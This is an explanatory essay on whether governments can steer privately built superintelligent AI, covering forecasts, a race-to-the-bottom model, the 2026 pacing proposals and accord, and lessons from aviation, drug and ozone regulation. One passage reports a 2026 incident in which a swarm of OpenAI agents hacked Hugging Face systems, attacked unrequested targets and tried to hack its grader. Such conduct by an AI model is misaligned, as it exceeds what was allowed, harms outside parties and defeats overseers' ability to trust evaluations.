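# Can Government Make Superintelligent AI Built by Private Companies Serve Humanity?

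## What would it take for a government to ensure that superintelligent AI serves humanity?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built it yet. The organisations closest to doing so are mostly private companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which compete for customers and capital. A company that trains the most capable AI models of its time is called a frontier developer. In *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race*, Mary-Anne Williams describes superintelligence as an explicit business goal backed by billions in investment, and judges that no government or international body has a coherent framework for overseeing it.

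Definitions of superintelligence vary. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a group based mostly at Google DeepMind, uses the term for a system more capable than large organisations of humans. Williams sets the threshold at the collective intelligence of humanity. A system that met even the lower threshold would be more capable than the agency regulating it, because that agency is itself a large organisation of humans.

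### How near forecasters think it is

Most forecasts that superintelligent AI will arrive soon depend on recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does the research faster. In November 2026 METR, an independent evaluation organisation that had spent three months inside Anthropic, estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

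That estimate was the largest single influence on the forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, which roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

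Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, is at least as worried. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he would have said it would take most of a decade.

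Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he puts the chance of such an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether better AI can keep accelerating research through many orders of magnitude with a fixed stock of chips. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that it can, and his median date for full automation is 2040. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a position between theirs. He thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and he warns against treating superintelligence in that year as the baseline.

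Recent AI progress has been closer to the fast forecasts than the slow ones. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were a little too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. These results are evidence against confident forecasts of slow progress, but weaker evidence about the feedback loop, which nobody has yet seen at full strength. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that progress will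 keep accelerating, and also that the current approach will reach its limits by the end of the decade.

Readers who doubt the predicted dates for superintelligence can also still take the problem seriously. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points out that claims about imminent superintelligence combine a view about where AI is heading with a view about speed and scale. If only the view about direction is right, governments face the same problem but have more time to work on it.

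### What serving humanity means

A superintelligence that served humanity would leave people in control, cause no catastrophe and spread its gains widely. People are in control if they can correct the system or switch it off, and can still change their minds about how to use it. A catastrophe is a disaster, such as mass death, from which civilisation might not recover. The gains include wealth, medicine and the power that comes with owning such a system.

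An outcome can meet some of these aims without meeting the others. Mary-Anne Williams imagines an AI that is told to maximise happiness and locks humanity into chemically induced bliss, where everyone survives but nobody is in charge. Conversely, a dictator with an obedient superintelligence would keep a human firmly in control, but most of the gains would go to very few people.

In the World Economic Forum article *How governments can halt the rise of unfriendly, unstoppable super-AI*, the economist Wim Naudé follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others in distinguishing two problems. The control problem is how to make sure that the AI has the same objectives as humanity. The political problem is how to stop its benefits from going only to a small elite. The control problem is close to what engineers call alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people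 intend. Engineers could align a system perfectly with the wishes of a company's owners and still leave everyone else worse off. A misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, and so could an obedient system in the wrong hands. A government that only certified the engineering would therefore leave the political problem unsolved.

Failures at some of these aims are also easier to correct than others. A country that shares the gains badly can tax and spend differently after the next election, if people still hold control. If they have lost control, they may never be able to correct the mistake.

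### Capitalist incentives and the instruments of the state

Capitalist incentives are the pressures that come from private ownership, investors and competition. Owners decide what to build and who may use it. Investors who paid for the chips and the staff expect a return, so managers are accountable for revenue even when they would prefer to wait. A company that spends six extra months on safety tests may lose customers to a rival that does not.

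This matters mainly because prices leave out externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. The first developer to reach superintelligence would keep much of the gain, while most of the loss from a catastrophe would fall on people who never did business with it. Naudé describes the contest as a race for a winner-takes-all prize, in which competitors are tempted to neglect safety for speed. The competitors he describes include government laboratories as well as firms, so rivalry can create this temptation even without shareholders.

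States have seven main instruments for changing what companies do:

- Disclosure: developers must report what they are building, how they test it and what goes wrong.
- Audit: an outside evaluator examines a company's systems and safety practices, which makes it a third-party audit.
- Licensing: a developer needs permission before it trains or releases certain models.
- Liability: a developer pays for the harm that its systems cause.
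- Tax: the state takes a share of the gains, or charges more for dangerous conduct.
- Ownership: the state holds part or all of a developer or its systems.
- Ban: the state forbids the development of superintelligence, for a period or for good.

Some rules apply only to models whose training computation reaches a set level, called a compute threshold. Policy instruments can also overlap. Naudé suggests a tax on superintelligent AI that rises with how unfriendly the system is, and notes that a high enough rate would amount to nationalisation. The instruments also differ in how much expertise they require of the state. An agency can collect disclosures without being able to judge them, but to license models sensibly it must be able to tell a safe one from a dangerous one.

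### Six conditions for success

To ensure an outcome is to bring it about reliably, without depending on luck or unusually good leaders. A government would have to know enough, want the right thing, have the power to enforce it, act in time, reach every relevant developer, and keep doing all of this for years.

It is hard to know what is happening inside an AI company, even for specialists who follow the industry closely. Less than three months before METR's estimate came out, the most aggressive model-based forecast at the AI Futures Project gave less than a 4% chance to the AI-driven speed-up that the estimate implied for one company. Mowshowitz replies that the companies had been describing their pace in public and that people should have listened. If he is right, officials need to believe what companies tell them as well as have access to information. *Won’t the situation get better once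 governments get more involved?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, cites a policy adviser's impression from June 2025 that the US Congress generally did not believe companies that said they were working on superintelligence. The same page describes policymakers who assume that the companies have their systems under control, and people in the industry who assume that regulation will fix the problem. These anecdotes come from campaigners and are more than a year old, but they show how a government could stay ignorant even if nobody hid anything.

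A well-informed government may still pursue the wrong goals. This can happen through regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence leads regulation to serve the industry at the public's expense. It can also happen because the state itself wants military advantage, surveillance or growth.

Power means legal authority, and also the staff and the will to use it against a rich company. In a federal country, the wrong level of government may hold that authority, or state and local governments may lose it through preemption, when a national law overrides their laws on the same matter. Christiano's forecast is about AI that could overthrow the government. Fines and court orders would not restrain such a system or an owner who commanded it, so enforcement has to work while the government is still the stronger party.

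Timing is therefore a separate condition. Lawyers use the term "pacing problem" for the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law governing it. Governments may also need to act before superintelligence arrives. Mowshowitz distinguishes milestones that forecasters often conflate, including the creation of a system, its effects on the physical world, and a point of no return after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. A law that took effect after that point would be useless, even if nothing had visibly gone wrong yet. He also asks that any plan work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later, which rules out both slow plans and one-off emergency measures.

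Optimists and pessimists disagree most about how far one country's efforts can reach. Naudé argues that a single country or region could bear the cost of dealing with superintelligent AI's problems, and that every country would then benefit. This is true of the gains, which can spread from one good system, but one country's efforts won't prevent a catastrophe if a careless developer elsewhere builds superintelligence first. States may then end up in a coordination failure, an outcome that is worse for everyone and arises because no party can safely change course alone. To escape it, they would need verification, meaning ways to check that a company or country is keeping to a limit it has accepted. Governments would also have to reach people other than developers, because anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and thieves can take a closed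 one. Lifland and colleagues think that if a US company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe and maybe the model itself.

Government control of AI becomes harder to sustain as computing gets cheaper. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of running a given AI workload falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The estimate excludes the cost of training new systems, and the trend may not last. If it does, controls that now have to bind a handful of companies would later have to bind a very large number of people, under governments that voters have not yet elected.

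### The arithmetic of six conditions

Suppose that a government has a 90% chance of meeting each of the six conditions, and that meeting some of them doesn't change its chance of meeting the others. Its chance of meeting all six is then 0.9⁶, or only about 53%.

This calculation assumes that the six conditions are independent. Without that assumption, the probability that all six hold could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. Each condition fails with probability 0.1. In the worst case, no two conditions fail together, so the probabilities of failure add up to 0.6 and the probability of success is 0.4. In the best case, all six fail together or not at all, so the probability of success is 0.9. The same reasoning gives the other rows below.

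| Probability of each condition | All six, if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Some of the conditions probably make others more likely. An agency that understands the technology will tend to act sooner, and a captured government will tend to underfund its own experts. This effect alone would raise the answer above 0.53. Other conditions may make each other less likely, since a state with enough power to stop any company has more to gain from misusing the technology, and a treaty that covers every country may take too long to negotiate. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

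The overall probability depends most on the weakest condition. If five conditions each have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.5, and all six are independent, the chance of meeting them all is about 0.48. Perfecting the five strong conditions would raise it only to 0.5. Endurance is also more demanding than it looks as a single figure. To have a 0.9 chance of lasting ten years, a regime can have only about a 1% chance of collapse each year.

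These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the probabilities. The result also depends partly on how many conditions the problem is divided into. If two conditions were merged into one and each condition still had a probability of 0.9, the result would rise to 0.59. Alignment might turn out to be easy, or companies might manage it without being forced. Humanity would then do fine even if the government met none of the conditions, so 0.53 is not the probability that things go well.

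Partial success can still be very valuable. If the risk of catastrophe were 20% with no effective government action and 4% with all six conditions met, a 0.53 chance of meeting them would bring the overall risk to about 11.5%, even if falling short had no benefit. That is far from reliable protection, but it is only a little over half the original risk. The assumption that falling short has no benefit is also too pessimistic, because an audit rule that covers four out of five developers can still catch a dangerous model at one of those four.

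## Why might profit-seeking companies fail to serve humanity on their own?

Companies make many products safe without government orders, because customers avoid products that hurt them. That incentive is weaker when the harm is rare, enormous, and falls mainly on people who didn't buy the product, as with a catastrophe caused by superintelligent AI.

### Who pays for a catastrophe

A company deciding how much to spend on safety compares the cost with the losses it expects to avoid. Liability law is meant to add harm to others to those losses by making the company pay for it. If a company has to pay for all the harm it causes, what is best for its owners is also best for everyone else. This works only as long as the company can pay. When the damages exceed everything it owns, it goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose only their shares, and the victims bear the rest.

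In September 2026, OpenAI was reportedly seeking new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Suppose a company worth that much has a 1% chance of causing a disaster with its next system, and that the disaster would cost $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year. Six more months of safety work would halve the chance to 0.5% but cost the company $50 billion in lost profit.

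For society, the delay is worth 0.5% of $100 trillion, or $500 billion, ten times its cost. For the company, it is worth at most 0.5% of $1.4 trillion, or $7 billion, because the company cannot lose more than it has. That is less than the $50 billion the delay costs, so the company will release the system on time. I invented the probabilities and the costs of the disaster and the delay, but the gap between what society and the company stand to lose doesn't depend on the probabilities.

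 Whatever they are, the company counts at most 1.4% of the harm.

Liability works better for smaller disasters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A company worth $1.4 trillion could pay for that, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it roughly the right incentive to prevent the damage, provided that the victims could prove who was at fault. The incentive weakens as the harm grows beyond what the company could pay, and it disappears for a disaster that would kill everyone, because nobody would be left to sue. The company probably could not pay as much as its valuation suggests, because most of an AI company's value is expected future profit, which investors would stop expecting after a disaster.

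Executives would die in such a disaster too, so they have a reason for caution apart from the company's finances. But an executive who cares only about their own life and family would still ignore the harm to billions of other people. An executive may also believe that holding back would save nobody because a rival would build the dangerous system anyway.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

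A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care whose AI works, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. The teams reach a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

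Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety *s* by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. But lowering safety also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With *n* equally placed teams, the expected loss from this is ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = µ/(*en*), and if µ/(*en*) is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety.

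If two companies both start at a safety level of 0.8, and µ and *e* both equal 1, a company that cuts its level by 0.01 gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008 from the better chance of winning and loses 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 from the added risk. Both companies therefore keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain equals the loss and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Both companies have cut safety by the same amount, so neither is more likely to win than when it started. Each now has an expected payoff of 0.25, but would have had 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety. Although both want to avoid the disaster, they face a coordination failure because neither can secure the better payoff alone. If one insisted on complete safety, the other would do best by choosing a safety level of about 0.82, which would raise its chance of winning to two in three.

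A law could reduce the risk and leave both companies better off. If a regulator enforced a minimum safety level of 0.9, both companies would choose exactly 0.9, the risk would fall to 10%, and each company's expected payoff would rise to 0.45. A selfish company in this race would therefore want the law, as long as it also bound the rival.

The risk also depends on how many companies there are, how much they dislike losing to each other, and what they know. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ = 1:

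| Companies | Enmity | Nobody knows any company's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Less enmity between companies always helps. Having fewer companies usually helps too, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, though a merger would also concentrate power over the result. The exception is when each company knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. Only weak companies then take risks, and a weak company is less likely to win against many competitors.

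Surprisingly, companies can take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. A company that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes few precautions if the second company is close behind, and more if its lead is large. AI companies now learn much about each other from released models and published test scores, so the columns with more information are probably closer to reality. Rules that force companies to reveal their capabilities could therefore intensify the race, though rules that make them reveal only their precautions need not. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement requires.

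The percentages are not forecasts, because the model has one race, one winner and no second chance, and it assumes that every precaution slows development. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that developers need some kinds of safety just to make an AI effective in the real world. That seems right for today's products, since few people would buy an agent that ignores their instructions. The model's trade-off between safety and speed then applies only to precautions that don't also improve the product. Those include many of the ones that matter most for superintelligence, such as waiting several months to study a system that already seems to work.

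### Can profit reward safety?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that rivals can copy. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few people do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sees similar effects, less often, among customers and the media.

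Other commercial pressures could work in the same direction. A business that lets an AI agent handle its payments needs to trust the agent. An insurer could inspect developers before covering them and charge careless ones more. Lawsuits have already begun. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026) describes a class action against OpenAI and a prospectus in which Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), former US homeland security official Nick Reese suggests judging AI companies the way people judge airlines, by whether their planes arrive on time and haven't crashed.

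Airlines have a strong reason to avoid crashes, because a crash is visible, everyone knows whose plane it was, and it kills the airline's own customers. An AI company may have less reason to prevent harm, because its victims may be strangers, and its customers can judge how a system behaves now but not whether a more capable successor would behave as well. Insurers would struggle to price the risk, because they rely on many similar past losses and there are none for a superintelligence, and they could not cover a $100 trillion loss.

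The lawsuit against OpenAI concerns a 2026 incident in which a swarm of the company's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. The New York Times later reported, as Duball recounts, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months earlier and that executives had pushed for faster testing, so the prospect of lawsuits and bad publicity had not been enough to make them wait.

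The consequences were mixed. OpenAI postponed its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", a real cost to its investors. Yet on the day of the Times report, it was reportedly trying to raise at least $30 billion. Basu also notes that Anthropic's prospectus set out a path to a value above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These risks clearly did not deter investors, though they might have paid even more without them.

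Mowshowitz has a different objection to the Race to the Top. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead on safety, which pushes others to race as well, and that even its best practices are badly inadequate. As a rough estimate, in the race model with µ = 1, an enmity of 1 and no information, a fifth company raises the risk from 75% to 80%. To offset that increase, a responsible newcomer would have to reduce the enmity among all five companies from 1 to 0.8. Amodei believes that Anthropic's influence has been worth it. His stories about recruits show that the influence exists, but not that it is large enough to offset the added risk.

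### What the companies asked for in 2026

In 2026, many companies asked for limits that would bind everyone, as we would expect if they were caught in a race they would prefer to slow.

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter, which later passed 1,300 signatures (Fist and Khan, *Should we pace AI self-improvement*).

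The signatories wanted the option to slow down in case it became necessary, but they did not ask anyone to do so yet. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing pausing to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to the car unless the driver can turn it off.

Amodei went further on 12 September, when he wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a misaligned swarm could do. He thought that an extra year or two, well spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

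- Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

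Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. ABC News reports that Elon Musk also agreed that development needed to slow down.

The government responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI of all kinds. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor assess it, and have independent board members oversee all of this. The signatories acknowledged that it might eventually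 make sense to turn these measures into law. For now, the accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord also let the companies choose their own auditors. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the auditing provision a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited assessments of this kind, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair because a company that can choose its auditor can avoid a strict one.

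On 30 November Amodei published Part 2, which outlines a possible law. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside their companies. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and regulate the pace of frontier development more generally. VandeHei and Allen add in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or release. With a 90-day wait, a company could go through only about four generations of self-improvement a year, however fast its AI became at research.

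Other companies made related appeals around the same time. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

### What the companies did

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. VandeHei and Allen report that it also pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks. A six-week delay sets a company back in a close race, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, but it is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain. VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks after his first essay, there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

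In early December the six companies that signed the accord agreed to dates for carrying it out. According to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026), each will form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls by the end of the month. The companies aim to set minimum internal standards and hold a first board-level review by the end of January 2027. These promises are specific enough for outsiders to notice if a company breaks them. But they are voluntary, the companies write the standards themselves, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

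### Trapped by competition or seeking an advantage?

One of two common explanations for why companies ask for limits while they keep racing is that each would accept a slower pace if the others had to, but not alone. In the two-company example, a binding minimum leaves both better off. Amodei says a coordinated slowdown would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

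The other explanation is that the companies are seeking an advantage. A leading company may keep its lead if it persuades the government to limit how fast all companies develop AI. Warning that a product is extraordinarily powerful also advertises it, especially before a stock market listing. Scientific American reports that sceptics see Anthropic's warnings as a possible business strategy, and quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl, who thinks the big companies are jumping on a "hype train" about self-improvement. Quartz sees an earlier essay by Amodei as partly a positioning statement. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, calls the proposals regulatory capture.

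Some details of Amodei's proposals are evidence against a purely selfish motive. He wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have complied with the new rules, and wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. A company that only wanted protection would ask for the opposite. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly argued for lighter rules for small companies behind the frontier. That would help most start-ups, but not a competitor about to catch up. These are only proposals, however, and they place little burden on Anthropic unless they become law.

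Other facts suggest that competition doesn't trap companies completely. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. An outside auditor costs very little compared with a trillion-dollar valuation, so competition can hardly explain why it took a White House meeting to set a date for hiring one. It explains much better why no company has paused training for a year.

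Both motives are probably at work, and their strength probably varies between companies and between measures. Competition explains why companies are reluctant to take expensive precautions alone. The search for advantage matters more when companies propose the exact wording of a rule. Officials cannot observe motives directly, but they can act without knowing them, because a law is needed whether a company cannot trust its rivals to keep a voluntary promise or cannot be trusted to keep its own. If opportunism is common, however, governments must also be able to write that law without relying on the companies' drafts.

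## How well have governments controlled other dangerous industries?

Governments have made several profitable and dangerous industries much safer, sometimes against the companies' wishes. Commercial aviation is probably the best example. Worldwide, a passenger boarding a plane had about a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed in 1968–1977 and a 1 in 13.7 million chance in 2018–2022. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives these figures, which Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated. The risk has fallen by about 7% a year, halving roughly every decade for half a century.

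### How flying became safe

The US government began certifying aircraft under the Air Commerce Act of 1926. Industry leaders wanted the law because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recounts, they believed aeroplanes would never reach their full commercial potential without federal safety standards. The standards became much stricter after accidents such as the 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon, and in 1958 Congress created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

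A manufacturer must show that a new plane design meets the FAA's standards before airlines can use it to carry passengers. Pilots and airlines need licences too. When a plane crashes, investigators publish the cause, and regulators can order changes to every plane of the same type, which makes other airlines safer too.

Regulation doesn't deserve all the credit. Barnett also mentions extensive training and better technology, such as systems that warn pilots of a possible collision. Comparing countries gives some evidence that institutions matter. In 2018–2022, the death rate per boarding was 36.5 times as high in the countries with the weakest safety records as in those with the strongest, even though airlines everywhere buy planes from the same few manufacturers. But richer countries also have better airports and newer planes, which may explain part of the gap.

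IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, reports that airlines on its safety audit registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for other airlines. Careful airlines may be more willing to undergo an audit, so the audit probably explains only part of the difference. The industry also learns less completely from accidents than its record suggests. Only 63% of accident investigations begun between 2019 and 2023 produced a report that met international obligations.

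### What the FAA missed on the 737 MAX

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed within the next two years or so, one in Indonesia and one in Ethiopia, killing 346 people. Both had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

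US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own employees, who know the product best. The FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing in 2013, and Boeing had 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

Boeing knew things about the 737 MAX that the FAA did not. In a 2012 simulator test, a company pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency, and no rule required them to. Boeing also had a financial reason to play MCAS down, because it had promised Southwest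 Airlines at least $1 million off each plane if the FAA made pilots train for the MAX in a simulator. Across Southwest's orders and options, the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reached similar conclusions in 2021. It found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also found that Boeing's process didn't give enough independence to the employees who did certification work on the FAA's behalf. A regulator can therefore apply its rules correctly and still approve a dangerous product if the rules don't require the company to disclose what it knows.

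In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the MAX fleet. But it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came three months later. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did.

Oversight became stricter afterwards. According to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026), the FAA took over the final checks on every new MAX in 2019 and limited production after a panel flew off one in January 2024. It returned the final checks to Boeing only in July 2026, citing eight months of data on production quality (FAA, 2026).

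Despite both crashes, 2018–2022 was the safest period in Barnett's figures. Aviation could survive a serious regulatory failure because each crash killed a limited number of people, and others could then fix the cause.

### Proof of safety before sale

Until 1938, an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. In 1937 one company dissolved the drug sulfanilamide in a toxic solvent, and the mixture killed more than 100 people. Congress then required manufacturers to submit evidence of safety to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug, but a company could sell the drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days.

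The sedative thalidomide exposed the weakness of this arrangement. It went on sale in West Germany in 1957, and pregnant women took it for nausea. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe abnormalities, according to *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). The United States had only 17 known cases, largely because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly told the manufacturer that its evidence was inadequate. The law gave her the power to do this, but a less stubborn reviewer might have let the 60 days run out. In 1962 Congress made the protection more reliable by requiring companies to get the FDA's explicit approval and to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe.

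Companies get this proof from trials that grow in stages, from a few dozen people to a few hundred and then often a few thousand, so researchers will probably discover that a drug is dangerous while few people are taking it. Trials can still miss rare harms. If none of 3,000 people has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that the true risk is below about 1 in 1,000, because (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The drug could then still harm several hundred people out of a million patients. Trials can also miss a small increase in a common illness. The painkiller Vioxx was on the US market from 1999 to 2004, and an FDA scientist and his colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease there.

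Proving that a drug works takes time, and patients may die while they wait. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. The number also fell in Britain over the same period, so the law probably explains only part of the drop. By the late 1980s the FDA was taking more than two years to review a typical application, and people with AIDS were protesting outside its headquarters. Since 1992 companies have paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and it now aims to finish a standard review in about ten months. If superintelligence could cure diseases, delaying it could also leave patients to die waiting, perhaps in very large numbers.

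Some researchers want to apply the same burden of proof to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that draws lessons from nuclear power and other risky industries, describes a proposal for "affirmative safety", which would require developers to show that certain risks are below set thresholds. The review found that researchers studying domestic safety rules were quite optimistic about adapting proven frameworks to AI.

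### The ozone treaty

Governments strengthened drug and aviation law mostly after people had died, but they protected the ozone layer largely because of a forecast. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, and other companies disputed the science and fought restrictions for about a decade. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but companies kept finding other uses for them.

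In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened it as the evidence grew, and rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund paid their extra costs. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join, and eventually every country did.

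The treaty has eliminated almost 99% of the chemicals it covers. According to a 2022 United Nations scientific assessment, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, and by about 2066 over Antarctica. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer among Americans born between 1890 and 2100.

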